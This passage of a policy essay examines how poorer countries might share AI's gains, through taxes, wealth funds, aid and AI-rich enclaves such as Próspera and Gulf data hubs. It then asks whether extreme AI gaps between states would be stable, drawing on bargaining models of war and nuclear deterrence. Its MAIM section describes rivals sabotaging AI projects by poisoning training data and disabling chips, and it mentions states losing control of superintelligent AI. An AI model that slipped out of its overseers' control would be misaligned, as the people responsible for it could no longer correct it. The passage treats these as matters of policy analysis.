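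Leicht would rather raise taxes on company profits and have allies agree on a minimum rate. He expects data centres to keep AI companies within reach of the tax authorities where they operate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that as machines replace workers, countries that host no AI business could lose tax revenue and get nothing in return. They suggest a joint agreement on taxing AI, perhaps through the G7 or the OECD, neither of which has any low-income members.

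### Buying a share of AI's profits

A lagging country could also buy shares in the companies that profit from AI through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). It wouldn't need another government's agreement to buy shares on most stock markets. Leicht prefers a fund that invests broadly to one that holds only AI developers, since most of the profits might go to other companies. He also warns that a government with a large stake in AI developers would be reluctant to regulate them, though this is a bigger concern for the United States than for a country like Kenya.

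Poor countries have little money to invest. At a return of 5 percent a year, a fund needs $20,000 to pay one person $1,000 a year. In a country with an average income of $2,000, that is ten years' income per person. Returns might be much higher during an AI boom, but share prices could rise before the country had saved enough to buy many shares.

Foreign governments could also seize or freeze the fund's investments. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

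### Benefit sharing and aid

International benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread AI's benefits across borders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money AI earns. The money could reach people as cash, company shares or grants from a global fund. No systematic arrangement for benefit sharing existed when *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., December 2025) proposed one.

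One option is the Windfall Clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. For example, a company might promise 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of world output (currently about $1.2 trillion). If it then made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $160 billion. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) contrasts this approach with leaving the spread of benefits to the market.

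No company has ever made close to that much, so the promise costs little today. But if a company did make such profits, it could gain $160 billion a year by escaping the promise, and its own government might want the money first.

Dennis and colleagues consider several objections to benefit sharing in general. One is that it may be redundant, because markets already make chatbots available in most countries. This objection is stronger for access than for income, since buying a chatbot doesn't give someone a share of the profits. Another is that sharing powerful systems could help people who want to misuse them.

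Another objection is that leading states may not want to share, or may use sharing to coerce weaker countries. Leading states do have selfish reasons to share. An American offer might win customers from Chinese companies or persuade other countries to accept safety rules. But the offer would probably come with conditions, and a small, poor country with little strategic value might not get one.

Government aid already moves money from rich countries to poor ones on a large scale, but it is shrinking. The OECD (2026) reports that its main group of donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their national income, down from 0.34 percent in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, aid fell by 23.1 percent, the largest drop on record.

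The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts about $152 billion in aid for 2026, on a slightly different measure, or 0.23 percent of donors' income. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa is likely to fall by another 11.6 percent, after falling by more than a quarter in 2025. The largest American technology companies will spend over four times as much on data centres this year as these donors will give in aid.

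If donor economies grew enough, even a small share of their income could end extreme poverty, but it couldn't make up for late adoption. If donors' incomes rose 20-fold, somewhat less than Coefficient Giving's central scenario implies for the frontier over 25 years, 0.23 percent of their income would be about $3 trillion a year. That would be more than $4,000 for each of the nearly 700 million people now in extreme poverty. Spread across all 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, it would be only about $560 each, far less than they would lose from a ten-year delay in that scenario. Giving this much would require donors to stop cutting the share of their income that goes to aid.

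## Can charter cities, economic zones and network states become AI-rich enclaves?

A country too poor to automate its whole economy might still automate a small part of it. For decades, governments have set aside small territories with special rules, mostly to attract foreign investment. Promoters of newer kinds of enclave want to go much further.

### Zones, charter cities and network states

A special economic zone is an area where a government offers businesses lower taxes, simpler rules or both. The government's ordinary courts and police usually stay in charge there. The great success is Shenzhen, which China opened next to Hong Kong in 1980. About 300,000 people lived in the area then, and more than 17 million do now. In 2019 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, counted nearly 5,400 zones across 147 economies, with almost half of the zones in China.

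The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in a 2009 talk. A government would set aside empty land, write a charter of rules for it and admit anyone who wanted to live under them. If investors doubted that the government would keep its word, a foreign country could act as guarantor. Romer wanted the land empty so that only people who chose the new rules would live under them.

In *The Network State* (2022), the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes that an online community form before buying territory in several countries and eventually gaining "diplomatic recognition from pre-existing states". No such community has gained that recognition. Srinivasan's Network School, which opened in 2024 in Forest City, a largely empty development in Malaysia, operates under Malaysian law.

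### What would an AI enclave need?

| Need | What a small territory can do itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Pay for them | Foreign manufacturers and American export permission |
| Electricity | Build power stations | Equipment, and often fuel or the host's grid |
| Data connections | Build a landing station | Cables that cross other countries' land or waters |
| Skilled people | Offer high pay and a pleasant place to live | Visas, if the host controls the border |
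| Legal certainty | Write clear rules and run a court | A host that won't repeal them |
| Protection | Hire guards | A state with an army and air defences |

Skilled people may become the easiest thing for an enclave to supply. Few people will move to the middle of nowhere for a better legal system. As Mark Lutter, who heads the Charter Cities Institute, told Bloomberg Law in *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare*, "You need the right laws, but you also need a lot of other stuff". But a data centre can operate in a remote place with a small staff, and capable robots would reduce the number of people needed further.

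Legal certainty and protection are harder to secure, because they depend on what other governments do later. A network state would have the weakest position, because its properties would be under the laws of different countries and it would have no army. Its members could still pool their money to buy or rent compute in several countries, so that no single government could shut everything down.

### How well did earlier zones work?

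The economist Jin Wang compared Chinese municipalities that got economic zones earlier with those that got them later. Zones attracted more foreign investment without crowding out domestic investment, and wages rose by about 8 percent while the local cost of living rose by about 5 percent. The later zones brought smaller benefits and diverted more firms from other parts of China.

Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti found that a major zone raised a city's GDP by about 20 percent. Governments tend to put zones in promising places, which could exaggerate the effect, but the result held in inland provinces, where the government had chosen cities by their administrative rank. Yi Lu, Jin Wang and Lianming Zhu found larger effects in capital-intensive industries than in labour-intensive ones. That is encouraging for an AI-rich enclave, which would also be capital-intensive, though it doesn't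 show that the neighbours would benefit.

Elsewhere the record is much worse. India's national auditor reported in 2014 that only 152 of 576 approved zones were operating. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate the growth of 346 zones in 22 emerging economies. The typical zone did not grow much faster than the country around it, and attempts to move zones into high technology often disappointed.

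Shenzhen had advantages that few other zones could copy. Hong Kong's manufacturers were next door and looking for cheaper workers, China had hundreds of millions of them, and the national government wanted the zone to succeed.

### Próspera and the Honduran state

Honduras went further with Romer's idea than any other country, and its experience shows how fragile a charter can be. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a left-wing account, describes how Congress changed the constitution in 2011 to allow "model cities". The Supreme Court struck the plan down in 2012. Congress then removed four of the judges who had opposed it and passed a similar law in 2013, creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs. Romer had already left the project, complaining that the government had kept information from its oversight commission.

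The best-known ZEDE is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The American company behind it, which has Silicon Valley backers, planned to earn money by selling land and charging residents for government services. Businesses there can follow the regulations of Honduras or of 35 other countries, according to Próspera, and can propose their own rules.

Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the main filing in its lawsuit against Honduras, says the company raised over $166 million and created thousands of jobs. The *Honduras Próspera* page on founder Erick Brimen's website reports 2,399 people with residency agreements in March 2026. Some of them may live elsewhere, because Próspera also offers e-residency to people abroad.

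President Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones, and Congress unanimously repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the law and the related constitutional changes had been unconstitutional. The court's spokesman said existing zones would also become illegal, but that the judges still had to explain what should happen to them, according to Stabroek News' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024).

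The company argues that Honduras had promised it 50 years of legal stability. The ZEDE law guaranteed investors' rights for at least ten years after any repeal. A separate treaty promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years, and the law gave everyone in a ZEDE the best treatment Honduras offered anyone under such agreements. The company also says that Castro's government had packed the court. Opponents say much the same about the court that first approved the ZEDEs, so the charter's security always depended on Honduras's judges.

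The company wants its rights back or $1.63 billion in damages, about $150 for every Honduran. It had earlier sought as much as $10.7 billion (Simson, *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras*, 2026). The case is before a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. The tribunal refused to hear Honduras's objections to its jurisdiction separately (*Procedural Order No 6*, 2026), so the case is going ahead on its merits.

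Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but a new conservative government rejoined in August 2026 to reassure foreign investors. Próspera's status is still unsettled. The zones "remain legally void", according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026), although Próspera still operates and in July signed a biotechnology deal with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA. In September, Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. The attorney general said the appointment had no basis in Honduran law and considered going to court, according to *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026). Days later, after the state had filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, the zone asked for talks.

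Even without the dispute, Próspera would be far from AI-rich. Its $166 million would have bought about 4,150 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each. With cooling and other equipment, these would draw around 8 megawatts, less than 1% of what a one-gigawatt campus uses. The chips for a campus that size would cost about $20 billion.

### The Gulf's computing hubs

The Gulf states can afford that. The sovereign wealth funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar have over $5 trillion between them, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). These countries also make their own laws and control their borders, so they don't depend on a charter that a host government could repeal. Dubai has created a financial centre with its own English-language courts, which Próspera took as a model.

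Cheap power is a weaker reason to build data centres in the Gulf than it seems. The Next Web reported that before the war, industrial users in the Gulf paid around $0.11 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. But Amelia Michael of GovAI, a research organisation, found that energy costs more in the Emirates than in the United States, according to Epoch AI. AI companies may be planning data centres in the Gulf partly to win over its investors.

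The Gulf states depend on the United States for chips and, to a large extent, for defence. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 showed how dangerous relying on the United States for defence could be. In March, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and disabled another in the region, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, the huge campus under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI.

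Iran justified the attacks by pointing to American support for the industry. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Amazon systems hosting Gulf banks and public services were also processing targeting data for the American military. Nobody had meaningfully consulted the Gulf governments about this. Iran then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the Emirates, Qatar and Israel. The Gulf's data centres had become more attractive targets because of American technology, and US protection did not stop all the drones.

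Epoch AI rated the risk of disruption to Gulf data centres as medium to high if the war dragged on, and the risk to Gulf investment as high. It expected companies to cancel projects more because the region would seem more dangerous even after the war than because of direct damage. The war also cut the oil income that pays for the investments. About 20 million barrels of oil a day used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were exporting a little over 5 million a day through pipelines that bypass it.

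The analysis dates from April, and Epoch AI called it tentative. Investors have since seemed less worried. EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* reports that they remain committed to regional data centres worth more than $80 billion. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), Soliman argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors hesitate about the Emirates. But the plans could still be vulnerable to another war. An attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a small country can't spread its data centres over a continent as the United States can.

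Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centres, because it produces only about 2 percent of world output. But 10 percent would still be a large share for an enclave. The six Gulf monarchies have less than 1 percent of the world's people, so they would have more than ten times the world average of compute per person.

The United Arab Emirates already had the world's highest share of AI users while the Stargate UAE campus was still under construction, so the campus can't explain the country's lead.

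### Growth zones, freedom cities and data embassies

Richer countries are creating milder versions of the enclave. Britain announced its first AI Growth Zone in 2025, at Culham in Oxfordshire. The zones offer faster planning decisions and help with grid connections, but British courts, taxes and employment law still apply. The zones avoid Próspera's legal problems because Britain promises investors much less.

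American "freedom cities", which are still only a proposal, would go further. While campaigning in 2023, Donald Trump proposed a contest to build up to ten new cities on federal land, and supporters have since lobbied for these cities to have lighter regulation. An American enclave could buy chips without an export licence and would have the American military to protect it, two advantages that Próspera lacks. *Trump's "Freedom Cities" Are a Devious Scam* (Anselmi, 2025) compares the plan to the old company towns, where one employer owned the houses and shops.

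A data embassy is a data centre located in one country but legally controlled from another. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of essential government records in a data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg has promised not to enter or search it, much like an embassy. If an invader captured Tallinn, the Estonian government could still run its digital services. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies operate data centres on Saudi soil under foreign law.

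Small countries could use the same arrangement for AI. A country with little electricity or land could run its own models abroad, and one in a dangerous region could keep a backup somewhere safer. Legal immunity would protect the machines from Saudi or Luxembourgish court orders, but not from drone strikes or an American refusal to sell replacement chips.

### Would wealth spread beyond the fence?

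Alder and colleagues found that Chinese zones often raised output in neighbouring areas too. Much of the benefit of a zone like Shenzhen came from its need for workers. Millions moved there from poorer provinces, sent money to their families and learned skills they could take home.

Suppose a zone produces $10 billion of goods a year with 500,000 workers who earn $10,000 each. If they send home a fifth of their pay, $1 billion a year leaves the zone for poorer places. Now suppose machines replace most of these workers, and the zone makes the same goods with 5,000 people who earn $50,000 each. If they also send home a fifth, the total is only $50 million. A 9.5 percent tax on the zone's output would replace the missing $950 million, but low taxes are one of the main things zones offer.

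A government that grants a permanent tax exemption before anyone knows how much AI will produce could be making a terrible bargain. According to El Imparcial's *Un inversionista tecnológico de 47 años quiere convertir el 12% de una isla* (2026), a technology investor wants to turn 12 percent of the Caribbean island of Nevis into a private city with its own courts and security force, free of tax forever. He promises $250 million for the local economy. Invested at 5 percent, that would pay each of the island's 13,000 people a substantial sum, about $960 a year. But if the city ever produced $10 billion a year, a tax of just 1 percent would raise eight times as much.

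Copying a successful zone may also help other places less than it did in China. After Shenzhen's early success, the Chinese government opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investors in 1984 and later extended many of the reforms to the whole country. Changing the rules cost little, and the workers were already there. A government could copy an AI enclave's rules just as easily and download an open-weight model, but it would still need billions of dollars for chips and robots.

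Migration has spread the Gulf's wealth beyond its borders. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, and many support families in South Asia. They are there because employers need them, and few can become citizens. If robots could build the towers and drive the taxis, the Emirates would have much less reason to admit foreign workers.

An automated enclave could still help its neighbours in other ways. It might buy their minerals and food, sell them cheap medical advice, or pay for a power station that serves nearby towns. A host government can write some of this into the contract, as long as other governments aren't offering the investors better terms.

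### The case for and against self-governing enclaves

Defenders value enclaves as experiments. A national government might hesitate to let AI prescribe medicines without a doctor's signature, but a small city could try it, and people who disliked the results could leave. If the idea worked, other places could adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera* notes that proponents see a Honduran ZEDE as a stronger form of the zones that transformed Shenzhen and Dubai. Defenders can also argue that poor Hondurans lack a good alternative, since they have waited a long time for their own government to provide jobs and decent services.

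Próspera claims in a lawsuit that it brought running water, English classes and school transport to Crawfish Rock, the fishing village beside it, and that 40 percent of the community depends on the project. Such dependence is also a danger, because a village that depends on one company is in a poor position to object to what that company does.

Many critics start with the people who already live nearby. Perdomo's *ZEDE Próspera* found that the zone had quietly expanded to 3.1 percent of Roatán, and a 74-year-old fisherman told Perdomo, "One cent doesn't stand a chance against a dollar." Indigenous leaders in La Mosquitia, in eastern Honduras, say a company promoted a "tech park" in their region without consulting them, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026). The right to leave protects people who chose to move to an enclave, but it does little for those who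 already lived next to the site and have no vote in how the enclave is run. Romer's proposal to build on empty land was meant to avoid this problem, but people usually live near empty land too.

The dispute over sovereignty is harder to resolve, because the guarantee that attracts investors also stops voters from reversing the policy. Fifty years is an especially long time to bind a country if AI might transform its economy within twenty. But investors in AI may not need such a long guarantee. Data centre chips last about five years, so even the ten years that the ZEDE law originally guaranteed would cover two generations of chips.

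## Would a world of extreme technological inequality between states be stable?

A patchwork world would be stable if states rarely fought or collapsed, even if many people hated living in it. Small enclaves need a state with an army to protect them, and many states in a patchwork world could feel nearly as exposed, because their neighbours' AI might be far better than theirs at designing weapons, running arms factories and breaking into networks.

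### A settled gap and an opening one

War is destructive, so two states that agree on the likely outcome can usually both do better by making a deal. Suppose that a leader and a follower dispute a territory worth 1. The leader would win a war with probability 0.95, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1. The leader expects 0.85 from a war and the follower expects −0.05. If the follower gives up nine-tenths of the territory, both do better than they would by fighting.

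A very large gap therefore need not cause a war if both sides expect it to stay about the same. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, because each hides information about its strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. This lack of trust is especially dangerous while the gap is still growing.

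Suppose that a prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and that the winner of a war keeps it for both years. A declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but its chance will fall to 0.1 next year. War costs it 0.2. If it fights now, it expects

0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the declining state would expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 = −0.1 from a war, so the rising state could keep everything without fearing an attack. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, which attacks because it expects more from a war this year.

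If the rising state also loses 0.2 by fighting, it expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 from war. Both states would therefore prefer a deal that gave the declining state 1.4 and the rising state 0.6 to war. But the rising state would have to hand over 0.4 next year, when no state or court could force it to. The declining state therefore, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept".

If the declining state's chance of winning stayed at 0.7, it could expect 0.5 from a war next year. The rising state would have to offer it at least that much, so peace could be worth up to 1.5 to the declining state. In this example, a peaceful deal is possible if the declining state's chance of winning next year is at least 0.4.

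Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that war follows when power shifts more between rounds of bargaining than the two sides would save by not fighting. One version of his model assumes an indefinite dispute between very patient states. In that version, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in a side's chance of winning between rounds causes war. A 60-point decline spread evenly over six rounds would stay below that limit, at 10 points per round. If war destroys half or more of what is at stake, no shift is large enough to cause it.

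A closing gap can be dangerous for the same reason. If followers are about to copy the leader's technology, the leader is the declining state. Sullivan and Feldman describe a future in which the United States reaches superintelligence shortly before China could, and has to decide whether to use its brief lead to stop others from getting there.

Even a technological gap that has stopped changing could still lead to war. Powell points out that a state may prefer war if guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose the leading state spends $50 billion a year defending itself against a hostile neighbour. A $500 billion war that ended the threat would pay for itself in ten years, ignoring interest. If robots made the war five times cheaper, it would pay for itself in two years.

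### How well does this fit AI?

A war over AI is most likely between countries that are nearly equal now. Malawi can't destroy an American data centre, so a widening income gap with the United States wouldn't change the military balance between them. But if either China or the United States saw the other pulling far ahead in AI, it would have both a reason to attack and the means.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any treaty, because nobody could punish it. The author thinks a country that alone built superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage. As one remedy, the author suggests AI that would refuse to help its own government disempower other countries. But a rival would need proof that the AI would refuse and that nobody could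 secretly retrain it.

A rising state might also avoid war by limiting its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states have created demilitarised zones and abandoned arms programmes for this reason. In the two-year example, the rising state could share enough technology to keep its rival's chance of winning at 0.4. American chip controls do the opposite, since they are meant to keep China behind.

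The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro raise another objection. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains their argument that if a state can clearly see a rival's arms programme, its threat to attack will deter the rival from starting one. Preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger, therefore requires uncertainty about what the rival is doing.

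States would find it hard to judge each other's AI capabilities. A satellite photograph shows the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. Developers also keep much of their progress secret, so a foreign government would need spies to track it. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence of its progress from METR's report.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a vague danger.

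Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as what it can do. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that raise or lower the risk of such an attack. Clark (2025) discusses RAND's research on this question in *Import AI 430* and concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He points out that warning policymakers how much AI could change the world might itself make an attack more likely.

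Experts also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the greatest danger, so a faster and more transparent race could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies that developers are already cutting corners on safety because of the speed of the race. In Powell's model, a faster shift in power is more dangerous, unless it happens too quickly for rivals to attack.

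### Nuclear weapons as an equaliser

Dependence on foreign AI is one reason to expect peace. An army whose drones rely on a foreign company's AI can't easily use them against that company's government. Foreign AI might also run the country's hospitals and power grid, so losing access to it in a war with the supplier's country would be ruinous even before the first battle.

Nuclear weapons could protect a weaker state without making it dependent on an ally. Fearon's chapter in the same collection uses North Korea as an example. Its population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small would have needed a powerful ally.

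Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more can outbid a strong one. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let one nuclear state conquer another.

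Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some others have a nuclear-armed ally, but the rest would have much less protection, and a country that tried to build its own nuclear weapons might provoke the attack it feared. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could help other states seize land in a similar way. But he guesses that better AI would favour defenders overall, because attacking troops have to expose themselves as they advance.

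### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrents?

A nuclear deterrent works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests several ways AI might remove it. New sensors could reveal submarines, AI could locate mobile missile launchers, and better defences could shoot down any missiles that survived.

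Fearon doubts that any attacker could be confident of success. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time. One breakthrough might expose every launcher at once, so the chances might not be independent. But the attacker still couldn't rehearse the whole attack before risking its cities.

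The weaker state could also adapt by building decoys or, as Andrew Lim suggested to Fearon, moving submarines into large inland lakes, out of reach of enemy ships. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the stronger state. Fearon points out that drug smugglers regularly get past border controls, and that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

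These countermeasures might preserve deterrence while making accidents more likely. A bomb hidden in a foreign city is harder to control than one in a silo. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that states losing ground might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

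Fearon makes a stronger case against a deliberate first strike than against an accidental war, because an attacker must be very confident that its plan will work, while a frightened defender may act on a false alarm.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a dangerous gap between states. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before that state could dominate them or lose control of the AI.

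Rivals would start with spying. They could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail, and after that launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If those attacks failed, they might fire missiles at the data centre or threaten unrelated targets.

In the two-year example, successful sabotage would keep the declining state's chance of winning at 0.7, so the two states could still make a deal the following year. Sabotage could also be far less destructive than a war.

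Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already deters states, because large AI projects are so hard to protect. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep sabotage from escalating, states would tell each other in advance how they might respond, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. AI inspectors might one day check a site without revealing its secrets.

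Critics doubt that the threat would stay limited or work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) see some promise in deterrence, but they warn that it could lead to military escalation and think it would slow AI rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to block hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

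Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

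Rivals might not get clear evidence in time to act. During the Cold War, spies could count missiles, but a sudden improvement in algorithms might require no new construction. Rivals would have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and waiting until sabotage no longer worked.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who is ahead in AI. Better defences could reduce the fear of falling behind. But if they also protected an American bid for superintelligence from sabotage, China might have more reason to strike before the defences were ready.

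MAIM would also do little for most countries. China might be able to disable an American project, but Kenya couldn't. A successful standoff between the United States and China could leave the gap between them and everyone else as wide as ever.

### How could weak states disturb the peace?

Weak states and small groups can hurt a strong state without defeating it. Fearon expects AI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and groups who use it to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread propaganda that destroys public trust. A state that has lost hope of winning a conventional war might help such groups while denying any involvement.

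Wider income gaps would also give more people a reason to migrate. In 2015, more than a million people reached Europe by sea, about half of them from Syria, and their arrival changed politics across the continent. Governments that lost their export industries could also run out of money for police and soldiers. After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, pirates based there eventually hijacked ships on one of the world's busiest trade routes.

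These crises strained rich countries without threatening their survival. With better surveillance, a leading state might find it easier to close its borders and protect its shipping. That could keep it stable while trapping people in failing states.

### What happened in earlier cases?

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It could expect the Soviet Union to build them eventually, so it was the declining state in the bargaining model. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

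The United States never attacked the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, and the monopoly didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. But the United States had practical reasons to hold back. It had only about 50 bombs that year, Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe, and the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953. A future leader with a large robot army and better intelligence would have fewer such reasons.

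The arrival of muskets in New Zealand had a much bloodier result. The Ngāpuhi, a northern Māori people, acquired large numbers of them before most of their rivals did and used them in devastating raids in the 1820s. Other groups rushed to buy muskets, and large-scale fighting faded in the 1830s, partly because few groups were still without them.

European empires often had a large and lasting advantage, but the peoples they invaded did not always give in. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed around 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. People may value independence enough to fight a war they expect to lose. Fearon also notes that a small state may fight a losing war to show that it will be hard to rule.

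Ethiopia kept its independence partly by buying modern weapons. Emperor Menelik II imported tens of thousands of rifles, some from Italy, and in 1896 his army of about 100,000 routed fewer than 20,000 Italian-led troops at Adwa. The victory protected Ethiopia for about 40 years, until Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas.

Japan closed the gap more thoroughly. In 1853 it couldn't keep American warships out of its waters, but by 1905 it had defeated Russia. Before the war, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct Russia's overconfidence by explaining its war plan, because that would have helped Russia win.

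States with powerful AI could find that they can't prove some military abilities without losing them. If a government showed that it could break into a rival's air defences, the rival would fix the vulnerability. A state that was behind in AI might therefore keep such abilities secret and seem weaker than it was until a war began.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The war on Iran is a recent example of unequal military AI. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. We can't tell from the war how much of the attackers' advantage came from AI, because they also had better aircraft and missiles.

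The technological gap made Iran easier to attack, but Iran could still hit back, and its drone attacks on Gulf data centres showed that its neighbours weren't safe.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its cause is disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

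North Korea has nuclear weapons and has avoided an attack like the one on Iran, which had none, though the two countries differ in many other ways. Other governments may still conclude that they need nuclear weapons before the gap in AI grows wider. If several tried to get them at once, they could create the kind of sudden shift in power that leads to preventive war.

### Is stability good for the states at the bottom?

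In the second year of the two-year example, the weaker state gets nothing if it keeps the peace. It still has no reason to fight, so the arrangement is stable, but the weaker state's people have lost everything that was in dispute.

Britain's control of India was secure enough in 1943 to survive a famine in Bengal that killed two to three million people. Indians could not vote out the government in London, which had little reason to fear that they could overthrow it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. By that standard, a country that depended completely on the leading state's goodwill would be unfree even in good years.

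War, especially nuclear war, could still be much worse than living under a dominant power, and people under such a power sometimes do well. West Germany and Japan became rich democracies after the United States defeated and occupied them. But the United States wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, which gave it a reason to help them recover. A leader without a serious rival would have less need for allies.

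Sullivan and Feldman expect many countries to be uneasy if the United States alone reaches superintelligence. They want the United States to win trust by building a democratic order, which they compare to its task in 1945 but consider far harder today. Even a sincere American promise to share AI's benefits would bind only the government that made it, and a later president could break it with few consequences.

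## Could an AI catastrophe stay within one region?

Somalia's collapse led to piracy, but no other government fell as a result. An AI catastrophe might also stay mostly in one region, or it might reach everyone. The earlier example of three regions at risk relied on an assumption about how closely their fates were linked. In practice, how closely they are linked depends on what goes wrong and how the harm spreads.

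### Routes of spread

| Catastrophe | What could confine it | What could carry it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of local infrastructure | Separate networks, manual controls, spare parts | Shared grids and software, lost exports |
| Seizure of power in one state | Strong neighbours, a small army and economy | Conquest, or sale of the same AI to other would-be rulers |
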